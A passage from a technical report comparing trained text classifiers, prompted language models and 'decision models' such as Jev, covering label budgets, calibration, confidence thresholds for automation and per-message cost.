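| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 2 | 350 | 500 | 375 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 2 | 350 | 700 | 500 |
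| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 2 | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| News topic (AG News) | 4 | 40 | 60 | 300 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 6 | 30 | 50 | 250 |
| Request to a voice assistant (SNIPS) | 7 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Encyclopedia topic (DBPedia) | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

Every two-label task needed at least 350 labelled examples to beat zero-shot prompting, while every other task needed at most 40. The average of 100, calculated from results pooled over all models and datasets, therefore describes neither group well.

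This looks like the opposite of the invented example, in which more labels mean more work. But the two groups also differ in difficulty. A few typical words are often enough to identify the topic of a news story, whereas judging grammar or answering a question about a passage takes more understanding of language, and large models start with more of it. Adding labels makes a task more work only if the labels are about equally hard to learn.

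Wang, Qu and Ye found the same pattern in *Selecting Between BERT and GPT for Text Classification in Political Science Research* (November 2024). They trained RoBERTa-large, an encoder with 340 million parameters, on 200, 500 and 1,000 examples and compared it with GPT-4o. On New Zealand parliamentary speeches with eight topics, RoBERTa reached an accuracy of 49.0% with 200 examples and 61.7% with 1,000, while GPT-4o scored about 41% with or without examples in its prompt. On party manifestos, also with eight topics, RoBERTa reached 53.9% with 200 examples, against 48.8% for the best GPT-4o prompt.

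The results were much closer on the two-label task of deciding whether a news article describes a good or a bad economy. RoBERTa trained on 200 labelled examples scored 71.1% and zero-shot GPT-4o scored 70.2%, a difference of three or four articles in a test set of 382. With two worked examples per label in its prompt, GPT-4o matched RoBERTa trained on 1,000 examples.

### Labels needed to overtake a decision model

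The models in these experiments are now old. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) measures how many labelled examples a bespoke classifier needs to overtake Jev, the first decision model. Jev received the name and a one-sentence description of each label but no examples.

Iqbal and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the same five English datasets: logistic regression on word counts, the encoder DeBERTa-v3-large, and Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight language model with about 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned Qwen with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. They used the QLoRA version, which also compresses the original model during training to save memory.

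They trained the first two classifiers on 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples, on 5,000 where the dataset was large enough, and on the full training set. They trained Qwen on 100, 500 and 2,500. At each size they used five random subsets for the first two classifiers and three for Qwen. A classifier counted as having overtaken Jev only if the whole 95% interval for its lead in macro F1 was above zero. The interval accounted for random variation in both the training examples and the test items. In the table, "100–250" means that the classifier was not clearly ahead with 100 examples but was with 250.

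| Task (dataset) | Labels | Jev's macro F1 | Word counts | DeBERTa | Qwen with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and offensive speech (HateXplain) | 3 | 0.514 | 500–1,000 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial news sentiment (FPB) | 3 | 0.752 | not reached | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Type of question (TREC) | 6 | 0.922 | not reached | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| Requests to a home assistant (HWU64) | 64 | 0.908 | not reached | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
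| Requests to a virtual assistant (CLINC150) | 150 | 0.978 | not reached | not reached | 500–2,500 |

Jev was easiest to beat on hate speech, where it made the most mistakes. Annotators labelled 30.9% of posts as hate speech, and Jev gave that label far more probability, so a few hundred examples may have been enough to teach DeBERTa the annotators' stricter standard. With all 15,330 examples, DeBERTa led Jev by 18.9 points.

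On CLINC150, Jev left almost no room for improvement. DeBERTa trained on all 14,939 examples scored 0.4 points higher than Jev, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.8. DeBERTa trained on 100 examples scored 76.3 points lower than Jev, because 50 of the 150 labels had no training example.

With 100 examples, Qwen was only 2.6 points behind Jev on the same task. Even without fine-tuning it had a macro F1 of 0.939, because it can read the names and descriptions of the options, so the labelled examples only had to correct its mistakes. DeBERTa had to learn what each label meant from examples alone. With 2,500 examples, Qwen beat Jev on all five datasets, although its lead on CLINC150 was only 0.4 points (interval 0.03 to 0.8). Šuppa and Kopčan found a similar difference when they trained models on the original labels of their conference papers. Fine-tuned encoders closed 59% of the decision model's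 shortfall, and Qwen3.8-27B with a light adapter closed 97%.

In this table, the crossover rises with the number of labels, but Iqbal and colleagues can't separate that effect from Jev's strength on the tasks with many labels. Results on TREC, which Pecher and colleagues also used, suggest that the strength of the competing model matters a lot. Pecher and colleagues needed about 30 examples to overtake the best prompted model, while DeBERTa needed 1,000 to 2,500 to overtake Jev. The stricter definition of overtaking explains only part of the gap, because even DeBERTa's average score didn't pass Jev's until about 765 examples.

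These results hold only when the right label is among a short list of options. On the two assistant datasets, Iqbal and colleagues divided the labels into fixed groups and showed every model only the 18 to 22 labels in the group containing the right one. On the other three datasets, each model saw all three or six labels. A real chatbot would have to choose the group itself. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to do that, it picked the wrong group for 6% to 7% of messages, and every model lost 5 to 6 points of accuracy. They didn't test how many examples a classifier would need to choose among all 150 labels at once.

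### Why small training sets give unreliable results

A classifier trained on 100 examples depends heavily on which 100 they are. If a label applies to one message in ten, a random sample of 100 messages contains 10 examples of it on average, but 4 to 16 is normal. In a sample of 1,000, the usual range is 81 to 119. Training adds more randomness, because the classifier head starts from random weights and the examples arrive in random order. An encoder has so many parameters that it can fit 100 examples perfectly in many ways, and the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one it learns.

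Pecher and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning experiment 100 times to measure how much the scores varied. Under their stricter criterion, the encoder outperforms the general model only if its average score minus one standard deviation is higher than the general model's average plus one standard deviation. Across their comparisons, this doubled or tripled the number of labels needed. The stricter number is more useful for a company that trains its classifier once.

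Published learning curves also tend to overstate how well classifiers perform with few training examples, because researchers often choose the training settings on a large development set. Iqbal and colleagues did this in their main experiment. Their development set for financial sentiment has 775 labelled sentences, so the classifier "with 100 examples" depended on 875. A company with only 100 labels might train on 80 and hold back 20 to choose the settings. Getting one more of those 20 sentences right raises the measured accuracy by five points, which makes it hard to tell a good setting from a lucky one.

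Iqbal and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a fifth of each training set held back for these choices. With 100 examples, DeBERTa's macro F1 on financial sentiment fell from 0.643 to 0.510. On CLINC150, none of its five runs with 100 examples did better than always guessing the most common label. The crossover ranges for DeBERTa and the word-count classifier stayed the same, but on CLINC150 Qwen no longer overtook Jev and only matched it at 2,500 examples.

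With 1,000 examples, DeBERTa did better in the repeat, and its macro F1 on the home assistant requests rose from 0.668 to 0.873. The repeat also changed how long the models trained, and the original schedule had probably stopped training too early on tasks with many labels.

### What a few hundred labels can do

Small labelled sets have worked well on some tasks and poorly on others. *Train After You Measure* (Lucca, 2026) used 722 emails from one inbox, labelled by its owner, and set 135 aside for testing. A word-count classifier sorted emails by type with 68.1% accuracy after 50 examples, 74.1% after 200 and 73.3% after 587, so the labels added after the first 200 did not improve accuracy. Always choosing the most common type would have scored 58.5%.

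Lucca also fine-tuned Tev1-4B, an open decision model, on the same labels. It scored 53.3% before fine-tuning and 76.7% after training on all 587 examples. The final score was 3.3 points above the word-count classifier's, a difference of four or five emails, but the test was too small to show which model is better. On three yes/no questions, such as whether an email needs a reply, the word-count classifier scored higher at every training size. At the largest size, it scored 93.1% and the decision model 89.9%.

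In the churn data, by contrast, simple classifiers trained on about 250 rows reached F1 scores of only 0.62 and 0.65, while Weisser and Lukassen measured 0.94 for the best prompted language model and 0.95 for the best decision model. The churn rule fits into a short prompt, but the trained classifiers did little better than chance on messages whose label depends on the brand. Whether an email needs a reply depends partly on the owner's habits, which are harder to put into a prompt and may show up in the sender's name or a few recurring words. Training also worked better in an energy study by Zschache and Hartwig (2026), where a simple classifier needed only 189 examples to beat every zero-shot language model.

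### Giving the labels to the zero-shot model

A company that has labelled examples can also put them into the prompt of its general model. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) tested this with Jev on assistant requests and legal clauses. For each new text, a program added up to 20 of the most similar labelled examples to the prompt.

With 5 labelled examples per label to choose from, this raised Jev's accuracy by 3.1 points, and with 100 per label by 4.7. A classifier trained on the same examples was less accurate than Jev with examples, by about 7.5 points at 5 per label and about 2.5 points at 100. That puts the classifier roughly 4 points behind Jev without examples at 5 per label and 2 points ahead at 100, so it overtook the zero-shot model somewhere in between. The drawback of giving Jev examples is that other customers' texts go to the vendor with every request.

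### What labelling costs in hours

None of these studies reports how long labelling took, so the estimates below rest on assumptions. Two people label every text independently, and a third settles their disagreements. For short, clear messages, each label takes 15 seconds, and the two people disagree on 10% of texts, which take the third person a minute each. For long or debatable texts, each label takes a minute, and they disagree on 25%, which take the third person two minutes each. Labour costs 40 dollars an hour.

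| Labelled examples | Short, clear messages | Long or debatable texts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 hour, 40 dollars | 4 hours, 170 dollars |
| 1,000 | 10 hours, 400 dollars | 42 hours, 1,700 dollars |
| 5,000 | 50 hours, 2,000 dollars | 208 hours, 8,300 dollars |

The table leaves out the time needed to write the labelling rule, train the labellers and label the test set. A test set of 500 short messages would add 5 hours.

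Rare labels can take far more labelling than these totals suggest. Lucca's training emails included only 7 offers and 8 spam messages, and the word-count classifier never predicted either label. In an earlier plan, Lucca had set 15 examples as the minimum for learning a label. If one message in a hundred is a cancellation, reaching that minimum means labelling about 1,500 messages, or 15 hours of work under the assumptions for short messages. A company can save time by searching for likely cancellations first, for example by keyword, but it will then miss the ones that use unexpected words.

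Careless labelling can waste much of this effort, at least when the examples go into a prompt. When Bodner replaced 10% of the example labels with plausible wrong ones, Jev lost 1.8 points. At 30% it lost 7.0 points, and the examples no longer gave a clear gain over sending none. Checking a random tenth of the labels afterwards recovered only 0.7 points.

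## Tests of decision models

TypeSafe released Jev on 15 September 2026, and within nine days researchers had posted 28 papers that tested it, built models like it or studied its use. Tang and Zheng (2026) audited those papers in *Typed Decision Models*, and many more papers have appeared since. The best decision models label short, clear texts about as well as the strongest prompted language models. They do worse than those language models on harder tasks, and usually worse than a classifier trained on thousands of examples of the same task. Their probabilities are reliable on some tasks and much too high on others.

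### How a decision model answers

A request to a decision model contains a state and a list of questions. The state is the text to judge, or a data record such as an invoice. Each question has a fixed set of allowed answers. Jev accepts yes/no questions, choices among up to 255 named options, and scores on an ordered scale. The developer can attach a definition to each option.

In the churn test described below, the state consisted of the brand and the message, and the single yes/no question contained the labelling rule. For "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt", Jev returned a churn probability of 0.99 when the brand was Swisscom and 0.07 when it was Salt.

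TypeSafe has not published how Jev computes these numbers, but open models show one way to do it. Laya, a decision model built on an encoder with 0.3 to 0.4 billion parameters, joins the question, the options and the text into one sequence and puts a special marker in front of each option. The encoder processes the sequence once and produces a vector for each marker. A small network turns each vector into a score z, and a formula converts the scores of the k options into probabilities that add up to 1:

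pⱼ = e^(zⱼ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(zₖ/T))

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature (T) of 1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising T to 2 gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the ranking stays the same but the top option gets a lower probability. Unlike a fine-tuned BERT, which has separate weights for each label, Laya applies the same small network to every option, so the caller can supply different options with each request.

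Some vendors also return a field called "confidence", which is easy to mistake for the probability of being right. Jev calculates it as (k × p − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options and p is the highest probability. An answer with a probability of 0.8 therefore has a confidence of 0.6 with two options and 0.73 with four. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audited seven open decision models and found that this field adds no information beyond the top probability. Asking some of the models several questions in one request also changed their answers without warning.

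### What TypeSafe says about the training

TypeSafe says that Jev has a new architecture and was trained with "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions". Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters to increase the reward its answers receive. TypeSafe has not published the architecture, the training data or the reward, so nobody outside the company can check these claims.

Laya's public code shows how such a reward can work. It uses proper scoring rules, which give the best average result to a model that states the true probability. Under the simplest such rule, the penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. If 70% of messages of a certain kind are churn, a model that gives a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a model that gives 1 has an average penalty of 0.30. *Confidence Is Not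 a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) points out that this is a property of the training goal and doesn't guarantee good probabilities on a new task.

### Whether an ordinary language model does the same

Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, argue that a general language model is already a decision model if a program reads its probabilities instead of letting it write. They give the model the text and a numbered list of options and ask for one number. The program writes the start of the answer, up to an opening bracket, so only a number and a closing bracket are missing. It then looks up the probability of each possible ending, such as "1]" or "12]", and rescales these to add up to 1. The closing bracket prevents "1" from counting as the beginning of "12". The model processes the prompt once and needs at most three short extra steps, even with 150 options.

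Li and Wagle tested an unmodified Qwen3.5-4B on the 231 public questions of JevBench, a test set for decision models. It got 188 right (81.4%), whether or not it wrote out its answers. Reflex 4B, a decision model that other developers fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-4B, got 184. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports that open language models without fine-tuning perform about as well as Jev.

Few early papers tested this explanation. Of the 27 papers in Tang and Zheng's audit that evaluated a model, 21 did not include a language model whose option probabilities were read in this way. The five that clearly did found no convincing gain in accuracy from the special interface. In one, a dedicated decision head and the model's ordinary output layer both reached 0.761 after the same training.

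Other studies found that decision models beat the language models they came from. Delaunay found this for open decision models at equal cost. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das measured gains of 6.9 and 7.8 points for the open model Nimble-9B on two tasks. These results are compatible with Li and Wagle's, because the decision models had received further training. Li and Wagle also found that training helped, mostly with small models and long lists of labels. On a task with 77 kinds of banking request, fine-tuning raised the score of their 4-billion-parameter model from 69.0% to 75.2% and that of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 22.2% to 60.5%.

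Reading a model's probabilities instead of its written answers prevents formatting errors. When Rafe and Das asked Qwen3.6-27B to write its answers to 600 assistant requests, it added a description to the option's name in 160 answers, and the program couldn't match these to an option. Its accuracy was 68.3%, against 91.2% when they read the probabilities.

In both kinds of model, an option's name can outweigh its definition. In an experiment that Tang and Zheng describe, researchers swapped the names "yes" and "no" but left the definitions in place. Jev ranked a random true case above a random false one 81.5% of the time before the swap and 58.1% afterwards, where 50% is chance. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that option names also affected an ordinary language model.

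### The churn test

Weisser and Lukassen ran 16 decision models, seven prompted language models and two trained classifiers on the Swisscom messages on 19 November 2026. The test had 317 rows, each with a message and a brand, including 231 different messages and 125 churn rows. The decision models were the flagships of the vendors on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, plus two smaller ones. The language models received the same rule and text and ran at their lowest reasoning setting, because a chatbot has to answer while the customer waits.

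In the table, "automated" is the largest share of rows that a system can decide with at least 95% accuracy, starting with those it is most confident about. The last column gives accuracy on the 81 rows whose messages have different labels for different brands. For open decision models, the name in brackets is the language model the vendor made them from.

| System | F1 | Calibration error | Automated | Accuracy on brand-dependent rows |
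|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision models** | | | | |
| Perplexity Decider V1.3 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 100% | 98% |
| Liquid AI d1.2-ultra | 0.94 | 0.03 | 100% | 99% |
| Nace.AI Drex Max | 0.94 | 0.02 | 99% | 99% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1.1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 97% | 99% |
| TypeSafe Jev 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 99% | 99% |
| HeyGen Decision 1 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 96% | 99% |
| Clef (Qwen3.8-27B) | 0.90 | 0.04 | 91% | 94% |
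| Span-02 (Gemma 4 26B) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 79% | 95% |
| Classify-1 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 74% | 83% |
| Mammoth-1 (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.87 | 0.05 | 77% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.87 | 0.06 | 59% | 83% |
| Reflex | 0.87 | 0.04 | 74% | 95% |
| Solar Decide | 0.83 | 0.08 | 25% | 75% |
| Elephant-1 (Qwen3.5-9B) | 0.81 | 0.06 | 72% | 75% |
| Clef Flash (Qwen3.5-9B) | 0.75 | 0.12 | 65% | 60% |
| Kev-4B (Qwen3.5-4B) | 0.73 | 0.10 | 32% | 62% |
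| **Prompted language models** | | | | |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.94 | 0.03 | 100% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 94% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.90 | 0.07 | 59% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 81% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.90 | 0.06 | 78% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.89 | 0.05 | 55% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0% | 84% |
| **Trained classifiers** | | | | |
| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | 0.65 | 0.11 | 38% | 51% |
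| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.62 | 0.14 | 38% | 60% |

The six leading decision models and GPT-6.2 Sol are too close to rank. The 95% interval for Decider V1.3 runs from 0.91 to 0.97, and even the interval for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 0.90, reaches 0.95. Decision models and language models performed about equally as groups. Their median F1 scores were 0.89 and 0.90, and their median calibration errors were 0.05 and 0.06, respectively. But the worst decision model scored 0.22 below the best, so a company has to choose and test a specific model.

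The trained classifiers were too weak to show what a bespoke classifier can do on this task. Weisser and Lukassen trained each one on about 250 rows, only about 65 of them from messages with brand-dependent labels, used default settings and didn't fine-tune an encoder. A 2018 neural network by Abbet and colleagues, who published the messages, reached an F1 of 0.82 to 0.84 on nearly the same English messages, even though it was trained on social media posts. Weisser and Lukassen also cite a 2026 test on telecom call transcripts, in which the provider's own fine-tuned classifier reached 0.91 and zero-shot GPT-4 reached 0.95. That test had only 28 churn cases. A well-built trained classifier would probably trail the best decision models by a few points rather than by 30.

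The leading models' scores may also be too high. The messages have been public since 2018, so the models may have been trained on them, and real customers are likely to write less clearly than participants in a game.

Weisser and Lukassen also measured the effect of turning a language model into a decision model, using a statistical model that allows for some messages being harder than others. On ordinary messages, decision training raised the chance of a right answer for the two small models made from Qwen3.5-9B, by 13 points for Elephant-1 and 10 for Clef Flash. On brand-dependent messages, all five decision models that they compared with their base models did worse than those base models. The drop was 25 points for Clef Flash and 17 for Mammoth-1, and the other three drops were within the range of chance. Decision training seems to have weakened these models' ability to work out whose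 customer is leaving.

### Harder and broader tests

Tang and Zheng warn that decision models often appear to match language models on tests where almost every strong model scores nearly perfectly. On harder tests in the same papers, Jev trailed the best language model by a median of 11.6 macro F1 points in social-science annotation and by 14.6 points in judging which of two answers is better.

*SO-Arena* (2026) found a similar gap with newer models. It compared 19 decision models and related systems with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and both language models scored higher overall than every decision model. The strongest decision models trailed Luna by about ten points, although the language models didn't lead in every domain. In the churn test, by contrast, six decision models had a higher F1 than Luna. Recognising a cancellation in an eight-word sentence takes little reasoning once the prompt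 states the rule, so this task suits a model that answers in one pass.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes a Decision Index for comparing decision models. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) lists these scores from the index:

| Decision model | Index score |
|---|---|
| D1 Ultra | 65 |
| Jev 1.14 | 57 |
| Perplexity | 56 |
| Microsoft Decision 1 | 54 |
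| Mercury | 53 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 48 |
| Clef Omni | 44 |

The makers of Mammoth report 65.9 for their own model, which would put it first. Mammoth-1 was nevertheless seven points behind Jev on churn and got almost a quarter of the brand-dependent rows wrong. A general index is therefore a poor substitute for a test on the company's own messages. (A community leaderboard, also called the Decision Index, is a separate project that runs 70 open models on 38 benchmarks.)

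Makers' own comparisons need similar caution. *Intern-Decision* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents open models that take a form with several blank fields and compute the probabilities for all the blanks in one pass. The 4-billion-parameter version averaged 90.02% over seven test suites, against 88.74% for Jev 1.13. *General Decision Models* (2026) shows how much such results depend on the task. The same Intern-Decision model scored 96.5% on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and 41.0% on a set about public opinion in different countries. On BBQ, seven other open models scored between 24.5% and 85.5%.

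Nace.AI has published less about its Drex models. Drex v2.0 is open and has 35.1 billion parameters, only some of which are active for each token. Drex Max is closed, and according to *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026), Nace's technical report mentions version 1.1 without explaining how the company built it. Drex Max did very well in the churn test, with an F1 of 0.94 and a calibration error of 0.02.

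### Against classifiers with enough labels

Rafe and Das compared decision models with classifiers trained on each task's full training set, which the churn test did not do. The most accurate of these classifiers was DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with under half a billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes Gemma 4 31B, a prompted open language model.

| Task | Labels | Jev | Gemma 4 31B | Simple classifier on sentence embeddings | Fine-tuned DeBERTa |
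|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in simulated office workflows | 2 to 5 | 73.2 | 74.1 | 70.2 | 79.3 |
| Requests to a virtual assistant (CLINC150) | 150 | 91.3 | 94.2 | 94.8 | 95.3 |
| Banking requests (Banking77) | 77 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 93.7 | 95.0 |
| Emotion in Reddit comments (GoEmotions) | 6 | 60.4 | 57.3 | 67.7 | 75.6 |
| Politeness of a request | 3 | 65.7 | 66.1 | 58.0 | 72.9 |
| Will a discussion turn into a personal attack? | 2 | 55.8 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
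| Does a participant hold a position of power? | 2 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 59.2 | 58.6 |

DeBERTa clearly beat Jev on the first five tasks. On the last two, no model did much better than guessing. The simple classifier is the same kind as the one that scored 0.65 on churn, but it beat Jev by 11.5 points on banking requests. It had far more labelled examples than the churn classifier, and a banking customer's request has the same label whichever bank receives it.

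On another emotion task, DeBERTa reached 93.8% and Jev 50.4%. The labels came from hashtags writers had added to their posts, so DeBERTa could learn how people use hashtags. Two small open decision models, decider-2b and a model adapted from it, scored about 80% because decider-2b's training data included the same collection. On the Reddit comments, which were in neither model's training data, they were no better than Jev. A vendor's high score can therefore reflect the contents of its model's training data.

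### What decision training adds to the same base model

Iqbal and colleagues isolated the effect of decision training by comparing Nimble-9B with Qwen3.5-9B, the language model it is built on. Nimble-9B adds only an adapter trained on 2,676 synthetic examples. The researchers gave both models identical prompts and read both models' probabilities in the same way.

| Task | Macro F1, base model | Macro F1, Nimble-9B | Calibration error, base model | Calibration error, Nimble-9B |
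|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistant (CLINC150) | 0.955 | 0.962 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Home assistant (HWU64) | 0.884 | 0.896 | 0.078 | 0.035 |
| Financial news sentiment | 0.749 | 0.629 | 0.168 | 0.263 |
| Hate and offensive speech | 0.487 | 0.470 | 0.340 | 0.336 |
| Type of question | 0.903 | 0.872 | 0.061 | 0.043 |

The adapter improved calibration on both assistant tasks and raised macro F1 slightly on the first. On financial news sentiment, it lowered macro F1 by 12 points and raised the calibration error by almost 10 points. The other differences are small enough to be chance. The loss on financial news came from neutral sentences. Nimble-9B labelled 285 of the 565 neutral test sentences as positive, while its base model labelled only 159 as positive. A sentence that states a company's sales without judging them is neutral under the annotators' rule, and Nimble-9B seems to place the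 boundary between neutral and positive differently.

A second comparison was misleading because of its prompt format. Tev1-4B beat its base model, Qwen3.5-4B, by 10 points on financial sentiment when both received prompts in Tev1's format. When the researchers gave the base model an ordinary multiple-choice prompt, its macro F1 rose from 63.5 to 73.1 and the advantage disappeared.

### Calibration and changing class frequencies

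Jev's calibration depends on the task. Rafe and Das measured a calibration error of about 0.03 on workflow decisions and on assistant requests, but 0.25 on four social-science tasks combined. A company can often correct this by using labelled examples to choose a new temperature. Doing so brought every decision model's overall error on the social-science tasks below 0.04, though the error on some individual tasks was still as high as 0.10.

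A temperature that works for one question may fail for another. The makers of Kev-9B set its temperature on questions with few options. On the 150 assistant labels, that temperature raised the calibration error from 0.051 to 0.377 because it made the model's confidence far too low.

Trained classifiers rely on how often each label occurs, so a change in these frequencies can also make them less accurate. Brom and Weigang gave a fine-tuned Laya five options and an empty message for each of a set of hard Portuguese items. It still chose the right label for 44% of them, compared with 20% for guessing. Its lead over Jev on this set came entirely from items it also got right with an empty message.

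Iqbal and colleagues describe a bank where complaints normally make up one message in ten, but four in ten after an outage. They simulated such changes by resampling their test sets with 50 different mixtures of labels. Financial sentiment was the only task where Jev's calibration error rose clearly more than a fully trained DeBERTa's, by 1.7 points. Averaged over 2,000 simulated changes, the difference was at most one point on every task. The gap between the models before any change mattered more. On the 80% of financial sentences where each model was most confident, Jev got 20.5% wrong and DeBERTa 7.9%.

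If probabilities are accurate for the old mixture, a simple formula adapts them to a new one. Suppose complaints rise from 10% to 40% of messages, and other messages fall from 90% to 60%. The odds that a given message is a complaint then grow by a factor of (0.4/0.1)/(0.6/0.9) = 6. If a message had a 40% probability of being a complaint, its odds rise from 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 to 4, and its probability becomes 80%.

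A company that doesn't know the new mixture can estimate it without labelling any messages. A program guesses the new shares, adjusts every message's probabilities as above, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats until the shares stop changing. This lowered Jev's calibration error under changed mixtures by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech. The hate speech error was still 0.254, down from 0.271, while a method that also used labelled examples brought it to 0.071.

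### Automating only the confident answers

A company can let a model decide alone when its probability is above a threshold and send the other messages to staff. If the probabilities are accurate, the best threshold depends on the cost of a wrong automatic decision relative to the cost of a review. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the model should decide alone only when its chance of being wrong is below one in ten, so the threshold is 0.9. Brom and Weigang tested this rule on Portuguese assistant requests. With Jev, errors and reviews together cost 25% as much as having staff review every message. With an uncorrected Laya, they cost 99% as much.

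Many companies instead set an accuracy target, which requires labelled messages. Suppose a company has 200 labelled messages and wants at least 95% of its automatic answers to be right. The invented figures below show the model's results at four thresholds. The last column gives the probability of seeing that few errors or fewer if the true accuracy were exactly 95%.

| Threshold | Answers at or above it | Wrong answers | Measured accuracy | Probability of so few errors at a true accuracy of 95% |
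|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 100 | 1 | 99.0% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 120 | 2 | 98.3% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 160 | 8 | 95.0% | 59% |
| 0.80 | 180 | 14 | 92.2% | 96% |

Choosing a threshold and measuring its accuracy on the same 200 messages can overstate the accuracy. If the company chose 0.90, the lowest threshold that meets its target, it would report that it can automate 80% of its messages at 95% accuracy. But if the true accuracy above 0.90 were only 94%, a sample of 160 answers would still show 8 errors or fewer more than a third of the time. With more errors in the sample, the company would have picked a higher threshold, so the one it picks is often one that happened to do well on these messages.

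A second set of labelled messages would show the real accuracy. A stricter procedure, Learn then Test, protects the company in advance. It starts with the highest threshold that has enough answers to test and moves down as long as the probability in the last column is at most 5%. Here it accepts 0.97, stops at 0.95, and automates 50% of the messages. Even with no errors, it needs at least 59 answers above the threshold for a target of 95% and 299 for a target of 99%.

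To measure how often the simple method fails, Brom and Weigang treated 2,000 labelled requests as the whole population, drew 1,000 at random, chose a threshold on these, and checked its accuracy on all 2,000. They repeated this up to 10,000 times for each model and target. When the target was hard enough to matter, the simple method missed it in 39% to 53% of the draws. Across 190 such evaluations with different models and data, the simple method failed too often in 147, while Learn then Test stayed within its 5% failure limit in all 190.

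This protection reduces the number of messages that can be automated, by an amount that depends on the target. For Jev on Portuguese requests, Learn then Test automated 974 of 1,000 messages at a target of 95%, compared with 993 for the simple method. At 99%, it automated 338, compared with 848.

Weisser and Lukassen calculated the automated shares in the churn test on the same rows they used to measure accuracy, and they warn that new messages would give lower values. An F1 of 0.95 on those 317 rows means that Decider V1.3 got between 11 and 14 wrong. To be confident of 95% accuracy on all messages, a company could accept no more than 9 errors in those rows. High overall accuracy also doesn't guarantee accuracy on a rare label such as cancellations, so the company needs separate thresholds for "churn" and "not churn" answers.

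On the assistant requests, Rafe and Das found that Jev could decide 93% of messages with at most 5% errors when they chose the threshold on the test data. Weisser and Lukassen report that the share was 53% with a guaranteed error rate. The two figures may not cover exactly the same messages, because the test also contained 200 requests that fitted none of the 150 labels.

Even a carefully set threshold is reliable only for messages like those in the sample used to set it. Brom and Weigang set one for Jev on English requests with a target of 95%, then applied it to translations of those requests in 51 other language versions. It met the target in 8 of them. Ordinary typos also caused a threshold set on clean text to miss its target, and a single typo could overturn even an answer with a probability of 0.9999.

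## Price, speed and energy per decision, and the volume at which a bespoke classifier pays

Whether a bespoke classifier costs less than a rented general model depends on message volume, the vendor's price and the cost of each mistake. By November 2026, the cheapest paid decision models among the leaders in the churn test cost about a thousandth of a cent per message. At that price, savings on fees alone rarely cover the cost of building a classifier, so the choice mostly depends on which model makes fewer costly mistakes.

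### Encoders against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared three fine-tuned encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT) with two prompted language models (GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5) on accuracy, response time and running cost. Two tasks were to classify the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) and of short phrases from film reviews (SST-2). The other two were to classify news topics (AG News, four labels) and encyclopedia topics (DBPedia, 14 labels). The encoders learned from 25,000 to 560,000 labelled texts, depending on the task. The language models received a short prompt that listed the labels and asked only for the number of the right one.

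Valdes Gonzalez ran each finished encoder on Google's Cloud Run, a service that rents out computing by the second, with two processor cores and 2 GiB of memory. The cost of a decision is the median response time t, in seconds, multiplied by the price of the machine:

cost per decision = t × (2 × $0.000024 + 2 × $0.0000025) = t × $0.000053

BERT took 0.147 seconds per SST-2 phrase, so a million phrases cost $7.79. The language models' cost is their token count multiplied by the list prices of 22 January 2026. The table shows the best encoder for each task and the two language models without worked examples.

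| Task | System | Macro F1 | Median response | Cost per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | RoBERTa | 94.84 | 0.62 s | $33 |
| | GPT-4o | 96.11 | 0.34 s | $843 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.45 | 1.31 s | $1,175 |
| Short phrases (SST-2) | BERT | 94.42 | 0.15 s | $8 |
| | GPT-4o | 87.00 | 0.38 s | $192 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.78 | 1.39 s | $327 |
| News topics (AG News) | RoBERTa | 94.63 | 0.19 s | $10 |
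| | GPT-4o | 87.93 | 0.41 s | $276 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.35 | 1.43 s | $441 |
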